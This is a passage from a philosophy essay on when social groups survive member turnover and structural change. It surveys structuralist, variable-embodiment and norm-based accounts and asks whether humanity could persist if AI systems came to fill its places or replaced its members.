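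In Hanschmann's example, a substitute replaces Paul Simon in Simon & Garfunkel, and the group ends even though its structure and function continue. One such case is enough to refute the claim that every group persists as long as its structure does. It doesn't show that this claim is false of courts and committees, so Greenwood's conclusion is compatible with some groups persisting in this way.

In reply, Lasagni discusses the band Florence and the Machine, which formed in 2007. Florence Welch has always been its singer, but the other musicians have changed. The drummer, Christopher Hayden, left in 2018, and fans seem to regard the band as the same one. Lasagni thinks that it would probably not have survived Welch's departure. This would be a problem for structuralists if another singer could have taken over her role. But Ritchie had already suggested that, as a limiting case, a place might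 require one particular person, and that some bands might have such places. If the singer's place in this band requires Welch, the band would end when she left, because nobody else could fill it.

This reply works only if there is independent evidence for the condition. Otherwise a structuralist could answer any counterexample by claiming that the missing member's place required that very person. Lasagni's evidence comes from the grounds of the structure, such as an agreement between the members or a record contract. The condition is real if these make Welch's presence part of the band's structure.

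Another of her examples shows how easy it is to misjudge such conditions. She suggests that the Italian party Forza Italia might require its leader, Silvio Berlusconi. He died in 2023, a year after her paper appeared, and Antonio Tajani took over as leader. The party contested the 2024 European elections under the same name, and most Italians treated it as the same party. If they were right, either the leader's place never required Berlusconi or the party could drop that requirement.

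Lasagni wants to conclude that keeping the structure is not always sufficient for a group to persist. She considers the objection that her own reply makes it sufficient, because she has put the requirement for Welch into the structure. She answers that the same structure could later have occupants who fail its requirements, and that the group would then not be the same. But by her own description, people realize a structure only if they meet the requirements of its places, so a band without Welch would not realize the old structure at all. Her reply to Greenwood is good, but it makes the structure more demanding and doesn't show that anything besides structure is necessary.

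### A committee that changes its voting rule

Lasagni's other main example concerns a change in the structure itself. A committee that chooses the winner of a competition has always decided by majority, and it switches to unanimity. This alters the relations between the members, since each of them can now block a decision. Whether the committee survives depends, she argues, on its charter:

- If the charter forbids unanimous voting, and doesn't let the members change the rules, the committee that votes by unanimity afterwards is a different one.
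- If the charter allows both methods, the same committee has simply moved from one to the other.
- If the charter leaves the method to the members, any method they choose is compatible with the committee's survival.

A group can therefore survive a change of structure if the new structure falls within the limits that the grounds set. These limits can allow changes that nobody expected. Suppose the committee's charter doesn't mention a spokesperson and the members elect one. The charter neither requires nor forbids this, so the committee survives unless another ground of its structure conflicts with the election, such as an outside authority's sole right to make appointments.

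It is hard to accept that the forbidden change would create a new committee. Lasagni says that members who adopted unanimity against the charter would probably face sanctions. But if breaking the charter had ended the old committee, the only one left to sanction would be the new one, which had done nothing before. This is especially awkward for her because she gives responsibility for past actions as a reason to care whether a group is the same. It seems better to say that the members tried to change the structure and failed. Their unanimous votes were improper, perhaps void, but the original committee cast them. The grounds would then determine which attempted changes succeed, and the committee would survive whether or not they did.

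A further problem arises when the grounds themselves change. Lasagni says that the Italian parliament survived its reduction in size because the change and the procedure for it were compatible with the constitution. But the constitution had itself fixed the old numbers, at 630 deputies and 315 elected senators, so the smaller parliament was compatible only with the amended text. It is presumably the same parliament because the reformers followed the constitution's own rules for amendment. Lasagni leaves open how to treat changes in the grounds and how to identify the grounds in the first place.

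The same reasoning applies to changes in occupant conditions. The Marylebone Cricket Club in London excluded women from membership for more than two centuries, until its members voted in 1998 to admit them. Hardly anyone thinks the vote ended the club. A condition on who may join can thus last for centuries without being essential to the group, if the group has a way to change it. The Grand Army of the Republic could perhaps have voted to admit the sons of veterans as full members, but it is less clear that it would have remained the same association, since much of its purpose was to honor its members' own service.

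### Whether people count groups by their structure

Experimental work supports part of this account. *Same people, different group* (Noyes, Keil and colleagues, 2023), which Ritchie co-wrote, reports six studies of how people think about organized groups. In the first four, participants counted groups with the same members but different structures as separate groups, even when the groups had the same function. For example, people who play chess together on Mondays and on Tuesdays can form two distinct groups.

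The fourth study compared clubs with tables. Participants told tables apart by how their parts were arranged, even when the tables had the same parts and were easy to take apart and reassemble. In the fifth, participants rated groups as existing in space and time as concrete objects do, which fits Ritchie's claim that a group is a realized structure and not an abstract pattern. In the sixth, they judged the same person exemplary as a member of one group and blameworthy as a member of another, even though the two groups had the same members.

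These results are evidence about how people think of groups, and Richardson could accept them by saying that the participants were counting sets of norms.

The studies are also less relevant to turnover than they may seem, because they kept the members the same and varied the structure, whereas turnover changes the members and may leave the structure as it was. Someone who thinks that a change in either structure or members makes a new group would agree with the participants about every pair of groups with the same members, and would still deny that any group survives a single replacement. If anything, the results for tables raise some doubt about Ritchie's later account, since people who count a rearranged table as another table might also count a reorganized committee as another committee. But the Monday and Tuesday groups can exist at the same time, whereas a committee that changes its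 voting rule has one continuous history, and people may judge the two situations differently. To test persistence, researchers would have to replace a group's members over time, reorganize the group, or do both, and ask participants whether it was still the same group.

### When AI systems could fill every place

On the structural account, a group whose members are all replaced by AI systems survives only if it has a structure and no place in that structure requires a human occupant. The AI systems must also be able to stand in the relations that the places require, and any reorganization must stay within what the grounds allow.

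Suppose that humanity has a structure and that only human beings can fill its places. AI systems could then do most of humanity's work without belonging to it. In Case 1, the remaining human beings would be humanity's only members, and humanity would survive if they could fill all its places between them. In Case 2, human beings are still alive, but if they had withdrawn from all of humanity's places and left the work to AI systems, the places would be empty and humanity would have ended. Humanity would also end in Case 3, however well the AI systems kept up its institutions. Similarly, the Sons of Union Veterans could not keep the Grand Army of the Republic in existence by carrying on its traditions.

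If only some of the places require human beings, as one seat on a British company board does, humanity could survive Case 1 but not Case 2 or Case 3. If none of them do, it could survive all three. The answer depends on what conditions something must meet to fill a place in humanity, and on whether AI systems meet them.

People might also change the conditions for membership. The Marylebone Cricket Club's members could vote under set rules, so women became eligible at a definite moment. Humanity has no charter and no procedure for amending one. If it has a structure, the beliefs and practices of a great many people must ground it, and these could shift gradually until AI systems were eligible, without anyone deciding to admit them.

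## The view that a group is whatever a rule picks out over time

Ritchie's later account allows a group to change its structure as well as its members, but she gives no general test for which changes it can survive. On Fine's account, every group has its own rule that determines this. He thinks groups are the same general kind of thing as sandwiches, rivers and cars. If we can explain how a car stays the same car when a mechanic replaces its engine, the same explanation should work for a committee that replaces its chair.

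### Things standing in a relation

Koslicki (2008) explains in *A Different Kind of Whole* that a ham sandwich can't just be the sum of two slices of bread and a piece of ham. On the standard theory, a sum exists whenever any of its parts does, so this sum would exist as soon as the ham did, even if nobody had baked the bread yet. The sandwich doesn't exist until somebody puts the ham between the slices.

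Fine therefore takes the sandwich to be the bread and the ham standing in a certain relation. He calls a whole of this kind a rigid embodiment and writes it a, b, c/R, with the things before the slash and the relation after it. Jacinto and Cotnoir, in *Models for Hylomorphism*, set out his principles, including these two:

- The whole a, b, c/R exists at a time if and only if R holds of a, b and c at that time.
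- The wholes a, b, c/R and a′, b′, c′/R′ are identical if and only if a is a′, b is b′, c is c′ and R is R′.

For the simplest case, which involves only one thing, *Acts and Embodiment* (Fine 2022) gives the example of Socrates under the description of being a philosopher. This is a distinct object from Socrates, and it exists if and only if Socrates exists and is a philosopher.

One of Fine's social examples is a married couple, John and Mary. The sum of John and Mary existed before they met and would outlast a divorce. The couple is John and Mary in the relation of being married, so it begins with the wedding and ends with a divorce or a death. As on Ritchie's account, the chess club and the nature club are distinct because their members stand in different relations.

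The second principle may count too many things as distinct. Koslicki notes that being between is a different relation from being surrounded, so one plate of bread and ham would hold at least two sandwiches. By the same reasoning, a committee in which one member chairs the others would be distinct from one in which the others have that member as their chair. Fine admits that this result is embarrassing and offers a looser principle, on which two wholes made of the same things are identical if those things' standing in one relation is the same state as their standing in the other. This helps only if we can already tell when two states are the same.

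In *Groups*, Uzquiano develops a related view, on which a group at a given time is just some members who meet a certain complex condition. For a queue, the condition would be standing in a certain spatial arrangement.

### A different whole at each time

A rigid embodiment can't replace its parts, so something else has to explain how a thing can change them. Fine's example is the phrase "the water in the river", which can refer to the particular water there now, which will be in the sea next week, or to something that rises every spring and is made up of different water each time. He calls the second a variable embodiment. It has a rule, F, that picks out the water in the river at each time. He writes the variable embodiment /F/ and calls whatever F picks out at a time its manifestation at that time. The variable embodiment exists at a time if and only if it has a manifestation then.

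Groups usually need both operations. The travel-grant committee at any one time is some people in a relation, and its rule picks out different people, or a different relation, at different times. Let R be the relation in which one person chairs, another takes the minutes, the other three are ordinary members, and the university pays the grants that they all approve. The committee's history might then go like this:

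| Time | What F picks out | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | a, b, c, d, e/R | The committee first meets |
| t₂ | m, b, c, d, e/R | m has taken a's seat |
| t₃ | m, n, c, d, e/R | n has taken b's seat |
| t₄ | m, n, o, d, e/R | o has taken c's seat |
| t₅ | m, n, o, p, e/R | p has taken d's seat |
| t₆ | m, n, o, p, q/R | q has taken e's seat |
| t₇ | m, n, o, p, q/R′ | The committee has abolished its chair |
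| t₈ | Nothing | The university has disbanded the committee |

The seven wholes in the middle column are distinct from one another and from the committee. The committee is /F/, which exists from t₁ to t₇ and has each whole as a part for as long as that whole exists. It survives both the complete turnover of members between t₁ and t₆ and the new structure at t₇.

This looks much like Wilhelm's series of stages, but F is supposed to be a rule, not just a record of who belonged when. F might be "the people whom the university has appointed to the five seats, related as the committee's regulations currently require". Appointments are then part of what makes something this committee, and the people in the café never appear in the table because nobody appointed them to the committee's seats. The rule also works if the university replaces all five members in one afternoon, a case Ritchie's account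 had trouble with because the five newcomers would be related only to one another.

If all of a committee's members retire in June and their successors start in September, a rule that picks out only people will pick out nobody in July, and the committee stops existing until September. But Fine allows the material of social groups to include buildings, places and perhaps rules or cultural objects. So a different rule might pick out an office and a set of regulations then, and the committee would still exist. Someone who agrees with Costigan that the Supreme Court could exist without justices could say the same about the Court.

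### Families and the Inconstants

Fine represents the structure of a group as a graph, in which places stand for roles and lines stand for relations. For a family of two parents and a child, the graph looks like this:

```
  FATHER  <--- spouse of --->  MOTHER
  (male)                      (female)
      ^                          ^
       \                        /
     child of              child of
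         \                    /
          +----- CHILD ------+
```

The places are like Ritchie's, and the family results when John fills the father's place, Mary the mother's, and their daughter Sue the child's. But Fine lets a place be empty, so a family with one parent can have the same structure as one with two. He also lets several people share a place, as in a family with two fathers. A graph may have many lines while a rigid embodiment has only one relation, so he combines the lines into a single relation that holds of x, y and z when x is male, y is female, x and y are spouses, and z is the child of both. The family at that moment is John, Mary and Sue in this relation. A whole that fills a place can also have its own graph, as when a company's department contains smaller departments.

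Graphs also show why Fine thinks that structure comes in degrees. If the members of a group merely share a racial or ethnic feature, its graph needs no lines between places, only a property attached to each place. A committee's graph has some lines, and a large company's has many. Fine expects groups with more complex structures to be capable of more complex behavior.

Fine doesn't think a group has to stay at the same point on this scale. A company can absorb other companies and close whole divisions, and a country can replace its system of government after a revolution. He sees no reasonable sense in which their structures stay the same. His most extreme example is an imaginary society, the Inconstants, whose policy is to change their structure radically every year. They might have a queen one year, an elected assembly the next, and a council chosen by lot the year after. If a group had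 to keep its structure, the Inconstants could never last more than a year. Fine says their existence would depend on continual change.

The Inconstants are a good counterexample to the idea that every group has a fixed structure. It's less clear that they would cease to exist if they stopped changing. Suppose a flood kept them busy one year and they left the assembly in place. They would probably say they had broken their policy, and hold a larger reform the next year to make up for it. People can break a policy and still be the same society, just as Lasagni's committee could vote improperly and still be the same committee. For Fine to be right, the requirement of change has to be part of the rule that defines the Inconstants.

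If a group's rule can only ever pick out wholes of a certain sort, Fine counts that limit as essential to the group. A family, for example, must always consist of a parent or parents and their children. Lasagni also thinks that groups can change their structure within limits, but she looks for the limits in charters, agreements and other social facts. Fine places them in the rule but doesn't explain where they come from.

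### A committee that needs consent to its own continuance

Some rules seem circular. In one of Fine's examples, a university department's by-laws require a majority to consent before it can set up a grievance committee. The majority consents to there being a grievance committee, and the resulting committee is one of the committees their consent was about. So the facts that bring the committee into existence already involve an indirect reference to it.

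The by-laws also say that no committee lasts more than a year without the department's consent. When the year is up, it isn't enough for the department to consent to there being some grievance committee or other, because a new one would satisfy that. It has to consent to the continuance of this very committee. Call it C. Part of C's rule is then:

> After the first year, F picks something out only if the department has consented to C's continuing.

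But C is the variable embodiment that F determines, so we can't fully say what C is without mentioning C.

Fine compares this with two definitions in mathematics. The first defines the set of natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. This is like the department's consent to there being a committee, because "smallest" means the smallest of a range of sets that includes the one being defined. The second tries to define a set as the set whose only member is itself, which is like the department's consent to C's continuing. People who believe that sets exist independently of us can accept both definitions as descriptions of something already there. But if we somehow construct sets, we can't use a set as material for its own construction.

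Fine suspects that committees avoid the trouble constructed sets face, even though committees also depend on us, because a committee's rule mentions the committee only within the content of somebody's attitude. For the department to consent to C's continuing, C needs only a partial kind of existence in people's minds. Children can likewise disagree about whether Father Christmas will visit them, although he doesn't exist. Fine doesn't explain what partial existence in the mind amounts to.

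The second kind of circularity is less worrying than it looks, because C's membership is settled one year at a time. At the end of the year, the department can identify C as the committee on which a, b, c, d and e have been sitting, and the rule has already settled who they were. Whether C exists next year then depends on this year's members and on a vote, much as each number in a sequence can depend on the one before. The department can therefore renew C without knowing its whole future. It still has to think of C as continuing, and not as being replaced by an identical committee, so some reference to committees remains.

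### What fixes the rule

Ferrario, Masolo and Porello, in *Organisations and Variable Embodiments*, call Fine's rule "a black box". Their example is the International Association for Ontology and its Applications, which changes members between 2010 and 2012 and has added the post of membership officer by 2016. Fine can say that one rule picks out the association at all three dates, but he doesn't say what the rule is, or whether the rules for different organizations have anything in common.

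They propose that each state of an organization must be reachable from the previous state by an action that the organization's own rules permit. In their simplified model, the only possible actions are putting a person into a role and removing a person from one. For example, John starts as both president and member, the organization makes Paul a second president, and then it removes John as president. No permitted action could turn an organization into a flower bouquet, so no organization could become one. Everything else about an organization can change, including its purpose and its rules for changing the rules, provided each step complies with the rules in force at the time.

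This would work well for the travel-grant committee, but it's less plausible for countries. Soldiers overthrew the Portuguese government in April 1974, which the old regime's rules didn't permit, yet hardly anybody thinks Portugal ended that month. Fine's remark about revolutions also suggests that a country can survive changes its rules forbid. Ferrario and colleagues focus mainly on formal organizations, and perhaps only those have to follow their own rules when they change.

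It's hard to say what sort of thing the rule is, even for a single object. Baratella (2023), in *Towards an Understanding of the Principle of Variable Embodiments*, argues that it isn't just a list that pairs times with things. A man called Tom who dies at eighty could have lived to ninety and still been Tom, but a list with ten more years on it is a different list. The committee, too, could have lasted longer, so the rule must be able to give different results in different circumstances. Baratella also argues against treating the rule as a set that covers all possible circumstances, because the existence of sets isn't part of what a person is. He leaves open whether the rule could be a function in another sense, a procedure that turns a time into a result.

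A larger worry is how many rules the theory allows. Fine says that any "suitable" rule has a corresponding object, but Koslicki finds no limit on which rules are suitable, except that they must assign things to times. Suppose a car exists from 1957 to 2000. One rule picks out the car in those years and nothing before or after. A second does the same until 2000 but then picks out an umbrella, and a third then picks out a sunflower. On Fine's theory, each rule has a corresponding object, and all these objects are in the same place from 1957 to 2000.

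There must be some limit, because the most generous version of the theory contradicts itself. Jacinto and Cotnoir show this with an argument that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose, for example, that exactly ten things exist now, and that for any selection of them there is a property that those things have and the others lack. There are 1,023 ways to select at least one of ten things, so there are at least 1,023 properties. For each property, take one thing that has it and form the rigid embodiment of that thing and that property. These embodiments all exist now, and they are all different because their properties are, so there are at least 1,023 things, not ten. Starting with more things doesn't help, because Cantor proved that even an infinite collection has more subcollections than members.

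Jacinto and Cotnoir avoid the contradiction by building wholes in stages, each using only things and relations from earlier stages. But this still allows Koslicki's odd objects, because a rule that switches from a car to an umbrella needs only a car and an umbrella to start with.

### Two rules for humanity

Fine doesn't apply his theory to humanity, and what follows is an inference from the theory that he might not accept. If humanity is a variable embodiment, what is its rule? Here are two candidates:

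- **The species rule** picks out, at each time, all living members of *Homo sapiens*.
- **The successor rule** picks out, at each time, all those then in existence whom earlier members accept as successors.

The successor rule must start from some first members, say everyone who was alive in 1850. It then adds the people they accepted, the people those people accepted, and so on. Like the grievance committee's rule, it refers to attitudes toward the group, and it uses the group's earlier membership to determine its later membership.

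So far the species rule and the successor rule have given similar results, because people usually accept their children as their successors. The results differ if acceptance has to be an actual attitude, because people have often refused to regard slaves, foreigners or abandoned children, who were all part of humanity, as their successors. A defender of the successor rule could fix this by including every human being automatically, along with anyone else whom earlier members accept. The revised rule agrees with the species rule about everyone up to now, unless earlier members have already accepted something that isn't human.

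The rules give different results if people accept AI systems as successors. In Case 1, the species rule picks out only the remaining human beings, while the successor rule picks out both them and the accepted AI systems. Humanity survives under either rule. In Case 2, the human beings who are supposedly outside humanity are members under the species rule. The successor rule gives a purely AI membership only if acceptance can lapse, since those human beings presumably had parents who accepted them. The repaired version never gives a purely AI membership, because it includes every human being.

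In Case 3 no members of *Homo sapiens* are alive, so the species rule picks out nothing. By Fine's condition for existence, humanity has ended under that rule. The successor rule may still pick something out. If the last human beings had accepted some AI systems as their successors, and those systems had accepted others, humanity would still exist under this rule, with only AI members. If AI systems had displaced people who never accepted them, the successor rule would pick out nothing either.

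Fine's theory doesn't specify which rule is humanity's. If Koslicki is right about how many rules it allows, there is an object for each of the two rules, and both objects now include all of us. In Case 3, one object would have ended and the other might not have. The series of stages raised much the same difficulty, but rules give us more to argue about. Two series, one with AI systems and one without, differ only in who belongs to them, whereas the two rules give different reasons why anyone belongs.

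Fine thinks that much of the unity of a social group comes from its members' shared thought that this is "our association, our congregation, our nation". This might seem to favor the successor rule, since people who accepted AI systems as successors might come to share such a thought with them. But human beings existed long before anyone thought about humanity as a whole, and the species rule includes them.

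Suppose Case 3 never happens, and nobody ever accepts an AI system or anything else that isn't human. The species rule and the repaired successor rule would then pick out the same people at every time. If a rule were only a list of results, they would be the same rule, and "humanity" could refer to only one thing. But if Baratella is right that a rule must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances, they are still two rules, because they would have given different results if people had accepted AI systems.

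The successor rule also leaves open whose acceptance counts. As stated, it would count an AI system as a member of humanity if a single engineer accepted it as a successor, even if everybody else objected. A university's regulations specify who can appoint people to its committees, but humanity has no regulations, so the answer would have to depend on its norms and on whom people recognize as having the authority to decide.

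## The view that norms and recognition keep a group in being

The fourth account of groups starts from rules and people's attitudes toward them. On this account, a committee lasts as long as the right norms hold. A norm is a standing expectation, written or unwritten, about how people are to act and treat one another. When m takes a's seat on the travel-grant committee, this works because the university has rules about appointments, and because applicants, staff and the other members go along with them. A clerk can't put r on the committee by writing r's name on its door. Similarly, if one engineer accepts an AI system as humanity's successor and everybody else objects, the engineer hasn't made it a member of any group. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose attitudes matter.

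### Commitments between members

Margaret Gilbert's theory, set out in *On Social Facts* (1989), starts from a group's members. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain, and neither may leave without saying so. Strangers who happen to be walking the same way have no such obligations to each other. Gilbert attributes the difference to a joint commitment between the walkers. As Thomasson summarizes the theory in *The ontology of social groups*, people form a group when each openly expresses a commitment to a shared goal, on condition that the others do likewise, and all of them know this.

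A joint commitment could outlast the people who first made it if members can leave with the others' agreement and newcomers can commit themselves to what the rest are already doing. The travel-grant committee could then survive if the university replaced one member a year. But the commitment has to remain the same one, which is hard to establish, because a promise between a and b is a different promise from one between m and n, even if the words are the same. If the university replaced all five members in one afternoon, m to q would have no commitment to join and would have to make a new one. The five people in the café could no longer award grants, but because they never released one another, they would have a good claim to be the group that Gilbert's theory describes.

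Thomasson points out that the theory also leaves out families, races and genders. It would leave out humanity too, since newborn babies haven't committed themselves to anything.

### What people use group concepts for

Some philosophers doubt that commitments or declarations can create anything. Nikk Effingham, for example, finds it strange that people could create a football team by talking, as if they were wizards. Thomasson replies with what she calls the worst magic trick in the world. A magician puts a left glove and a right glove into a hat and pulls out a pair of gloves. Nobody is amazed, because there is nothing more to a pair of gloves than a left one and a right one. Likewise, if a department with the authority to do so nominates three people for a climate committee, and they accept, there is a climate committee.

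Thomasson thinks that philosophers should ask what people need the concept of a group for before they ask what a group is. The answer may vary. Gilbert's concept helps to decide when a group is responsible for something, while other concepts help social scientists to explain patterns of income or reformers to identify injustice. These concepts needn't compete. But Thomasson also thinks that concepts such as *court*, *club* and *working class* all help people to know whom to obey, whom to ask for help and what others expect of them.

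She therefore proposes that people form a social group when norms unite them. The norms can cover how members behave, how members in different positions relate to one another, or how outsiders treat members. An army has all three kinds. A book club's only norm may be that members read the book, and a secret society can't expect outsiders to treat its members specially, because outsiders don't know who they are. People with hazel eyes aren't a social group, because no norms apply to them in particular. Left-handed people could be one in a society that thought them in league with the devil.

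On this view, a group can end while all its members are still alive. The slaveholding society of the American South had categories for people with one African grandparent or great-grandparent, with their own legal rights and duties. Thomasson thinks these groups stopped existing when the norms faded, although people with such ancestry continued to exist.

Thomasson doesn't say what happens in complete turnover, but her view naturally extends to groups surviving it if the same norms come to apply to new people. The travel-grant committee would then survive even sudden replacement, provided that the university and its applicants treated m to q as they had treated a to e. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, Thomasson thinks that norms show up in people's expectations, and in their discomfort or offense when someone breaks them. The engineer fails because one person's opinion changes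 few of these expectations and reactions.

It is less clear what counts as having the same norms. Armies have changed their rules about who may serve, what soldiers wear and how officers may punish them, without becoming new armies. Two committees in different universities could also have norms that match word for word. To tell the committees apart by their norms, we have to say that each set of norms concerns one committee in particular, much as the consent in Fine's example had to be consent to that very committee's continuing.

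### Grounds and anchors

Epstein distinguishes the facts that make someone a member of a group from the facts that set the conditions for membership. For example, m is on a faculty committee at Tufts because the faculty elected m. Facts of this first kind are often called grounds. Being elected makes someone a member because the faculty once enacted a chapter of its handbook that set this condition. Epstein calls facts of this second kind anchors. Anchors differ from the causes of a rule. A survey of other universities might have led the faculty to adopt the rule, but the enactment is what makes it the rule. Anchors needn't be votes. Nobody enacted the conditions for belonging to a group of street musicians, and Epstein thinks that thousands of past performances, together with people's attitudes to them, set those conditions.

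He proposes four profiles for any kind of group. The construction profile covers how groups of that kind begin, last and gain members, and what makes two of them the same. The "extra essentials" profile lists other things such groups always have, such as powers and duties. The anchor profile gives the facts that put all this in place. The accident profile covers whatever else is worth knowing, such as how large such groups usually are. For two of his examples, the first three profiles look roughly like this:

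| | Street musicians | Tufts faculty committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins when** | People start playing together | The faculty votes to set it up |
| **Lasts as long as** | The playing continues, with only short breaks | The college exists and the faculty hasn't disbanded it |
| **Is the same group if** | It began at about the same time and place | It began with the same act of the faculty |
| **Powers and norms** | It shouldn't block traffic, and passers-by may ignore it | It can hold meetings and create subcommittees |
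| **Anchors** | Practices, intentions and regularities on the street | Mostly the votes that enacted the handbook |

The musicians could all be replaced within hours. If players come and go between ten in the morning and two in the afternoon, the group might have none of its first members by noon, but it would still be the same group because the music never stopped. It would end when the playing stopped at two, even if everyone stayed to chat. The committee, by contrast, can do nothing for months and still exist.

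Epstein uses an example to show why powers need a profile of their own. Alice, Bob and Carol make up two groups throughout January 2017, one with the right to assign parking spaces and the other with the right to assign mailboxes. The groups have the same members for the same period, so their construction does not distinguish them. Epstein also cites a real case, the boards of the Massachusetts Department of Transportation and of the Boston area's public transit authority, which had the same members but different powers.

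The anchors of a group can be much older than its members. The professors who enacted the Tufts handbook may all have retired or died, but the conditions they set still determine who is on a committee.

### Perpetual succession

Lawyers have long needed bodies that outlive their members, and William Blackstone explained why in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). If someone gives land for a place of learning to twenty people as individuals, the land needs a new legal transfer each time a successor replaces one of them. English law avoided this by treating a corporation's past, present and future members as one person, "a person that never dies". Blackstone compared this person to the River Thames, which is still the same river although its parts change at every instant.

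Delaware's corporation law gives every corporation the power to "have perpetual succession by its corporate name", unless its founding certificate sets a limit. The corporation keeps its property and debts when one shareholder or director replaces another.

If a corporation exists because the law treats certain people as one body, as the norms account holds, then the law's treating earlier and later members as the same body is part of what makes it the same corporation. Someone who thinks that a later committee merely succeeds an earlier one could instead call that treatment a useful fiction.

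Blackstone thought a corporation could survive the gradual replacement of all its members, but not if it had no members left. He listed the natural death of all its members among the ways a corporation could end.

### Groups with no members

Costigan disagrees about the last point. He thinks the Supreme Court could exist without justices, and from cases like this he concludes that organized groups, such as teams, committees and courts, are abstract artifacts. He takes the idea from Thomasson's earlier work on fictional characters, which distinguishes what a thing needs to begin existing from what it needs to keep existing. A hammer needs its maker only to begin existing, but it needs its matter the whole time. A symphony, which Costigan counts as an abstract artifact, also needs somebody to compose it, but it can outlast every score and recording as long as someone remembers how it goes.

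His best example is a college basketball team whose players all graduate in the spring while the coach is recruiting new ones who will enroll in the fall. Over the summer the team has no players, but the college still employs its coach and still counts it among its teams. In a second example, a college water polo team stops existing when the athletic director dissolves it, even though all its players carry on as a club with the same coach and opponents.

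He also thinks a group can exist before anyone belongs to it. A president could create a commission on fitness and appoint its members later. The Supreme Court, he suggests, came into existence when the Constitution took effect in March 1789, although the first justice wasn't sworn in until October. This case is weaker, because Congress didn't set the number of justices until September, so we might say the Court was only planned in the spring.

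In all these examples, as Costigan accepts, somebody other than a member keeps the group going. The team depends on the coach and the athletic director, and the Court depends on a society that understands and respects the Constitution. He adds that if humanity were wiped out, books would remain as physical objects, but literary works would no longer exist, because they need a society that can make sense of them.

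### A company that nobody belongs to

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that a US company could be left permanently without human members. He mainly considers limited liability companies, a common type of business whose owners are called members. These companies can already go without members temporarily. For example, a family company might pass to the surviving parent and then give the children thirty days after that parent's death to decide whether to join. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves only after 90 consecutive days without members.

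Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, noticed that the statute lists the rules a company's own agreement can't change, and that the 90-day rule isn't among them. So a founder could apparently set up a company, have its agreement give legal effect to software's decisions, and then leave. The company could go on making contracts, owning property and going to court. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an older version of the idea in 1986, a corporation that bought back all its own shares and so had no owners.

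The main legal objection comes from Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. New York's statute defines such a company as an organization "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company stops being one when its last member leaves. He also expects courts to reject the whole arrangement as an abuse of the statutes. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers that the definition can't override the statute's later rules, which describe companies that continue for a time with no members. Virginia's law also covers companies that start with none. He argues that if the definition allows a gap, it can't determine how long the gap may last. He adds that if courts insisted on members, companies could be members of one another. It would also be enough for one state to allow memberless companies, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs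 to the law of the state where it was formed.

Bayern's answer defeats the argument from the definition, but his examples of gaps only modestly support his conclusion. The legislatures that allowed gaps expected someone to fill them, as the coach expects to fill the team. A court could accept a temporary gap in membership and still object to a company designed to have no members permanently.

Other scholars have treated the argument as established. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, writes that Bayern "demonstrated" it. LoPucki was alarmed enough to suggest that human survival might depend on rejecting it. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern maintained that his ideas work without fundamental legal reform, but granted that everything in law is open to dispute. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*,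 reports that several states had by then changed their business law to accommodate companies that run entirely on computer code.

Legislatures have since mostly moved against legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against it between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organization, has challenged Utah's in court. Tennessee's governor signed another such law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

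These laws don't obviously prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is the company, not the software. Bills in the Missouri House of Representatives and the Ohio Legislature come closer, because they would stop AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. But software might direct a company through its founding agreement without holding these posts. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, Oklahoma's bill wouldn't affect companies that the law recognized before November 2026.

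Even if Bayern is right, his company has no members, human or AI. The software is more like the committee's regulations than like anyone on the committee. But his argument shows how far recognition can go, because if a state's law treats something as a company, it may not matter that nobody belongs to it.

### Who recognizes humanity

None of these writers applies the view to humanity, so what follows is an inference from it. In each of their clearest examples, people outside the group uphold its norms. The university recognizes the travel-grant committee, the college recognizes its team, and the state recognizes Bayern's company. Humanity has no outsiders who uphold its norms, keep a register of its members, or have the authority to disband it.

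This needn't defeat the view, because a secret society can survive without recognition from outsiders, and so has humanity. Until now, the people who recognized humanity were its own members. In Cases 1 and 2, there are still human beings to consult, but in Case 3 the only possible recognizers are the AI successors. If they call themselves humanity, teach its history and keep its laws, does that make them humanity?

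This reasoning is circular, because the AI systems' word counts as humanity's own only if they already belong to humanity, and on this account they belong only if the right recognizers say so. The founders of a book club don't have this problem, because the club is new and whoever agrees to be in it is a member. The AI systems would be claiming to be a group that already existed. The citizens of Rome made a similar claim in 1144, when they rebelled against the pope's government and set up a senate, which they presented as the restored Senate of ancient Rome. The ancient Senate had been gone for about five centuries, and hardly any historian would say that the rebels brought it back, however sincere they were.

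The AI successors might have a much better case than the Romans, because they could follow the last human beings without a gap and might take over human norms that still worked. But it is hard to believe that their own use of the name could be decisive. Two companies that are members of each other can satisfy a rule about membership only because a separate state accepts both. In Case 3, the AI systems would have only one another to vouch for them.

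Costigan's example of the basketball team suggests a different role for AI systems. Suppose the last human beings die, but AI systems are looking after frozen embryos and intend to raise the children. Like the coach in the summer, the AI systems might keep humanity in existence until it had members again, without being members themselves. This is possible only if humanity can exist without members. Costigan's argument covers things that people deliberately create, but nobody deliberately created humanity.

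### Whether people alive today can settle it

An obvious way out of the circle is to let existing norms decide, but those norms can be local and can change. The Tennessee act explicitly excludes AI systems from the legal definition of "human being", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), but it is one state's law and a later legislature could repeal it. The Regulatory Review criticizes laws of this kind because they have no expiry date and don't distinguish today's AI systems from later ones.

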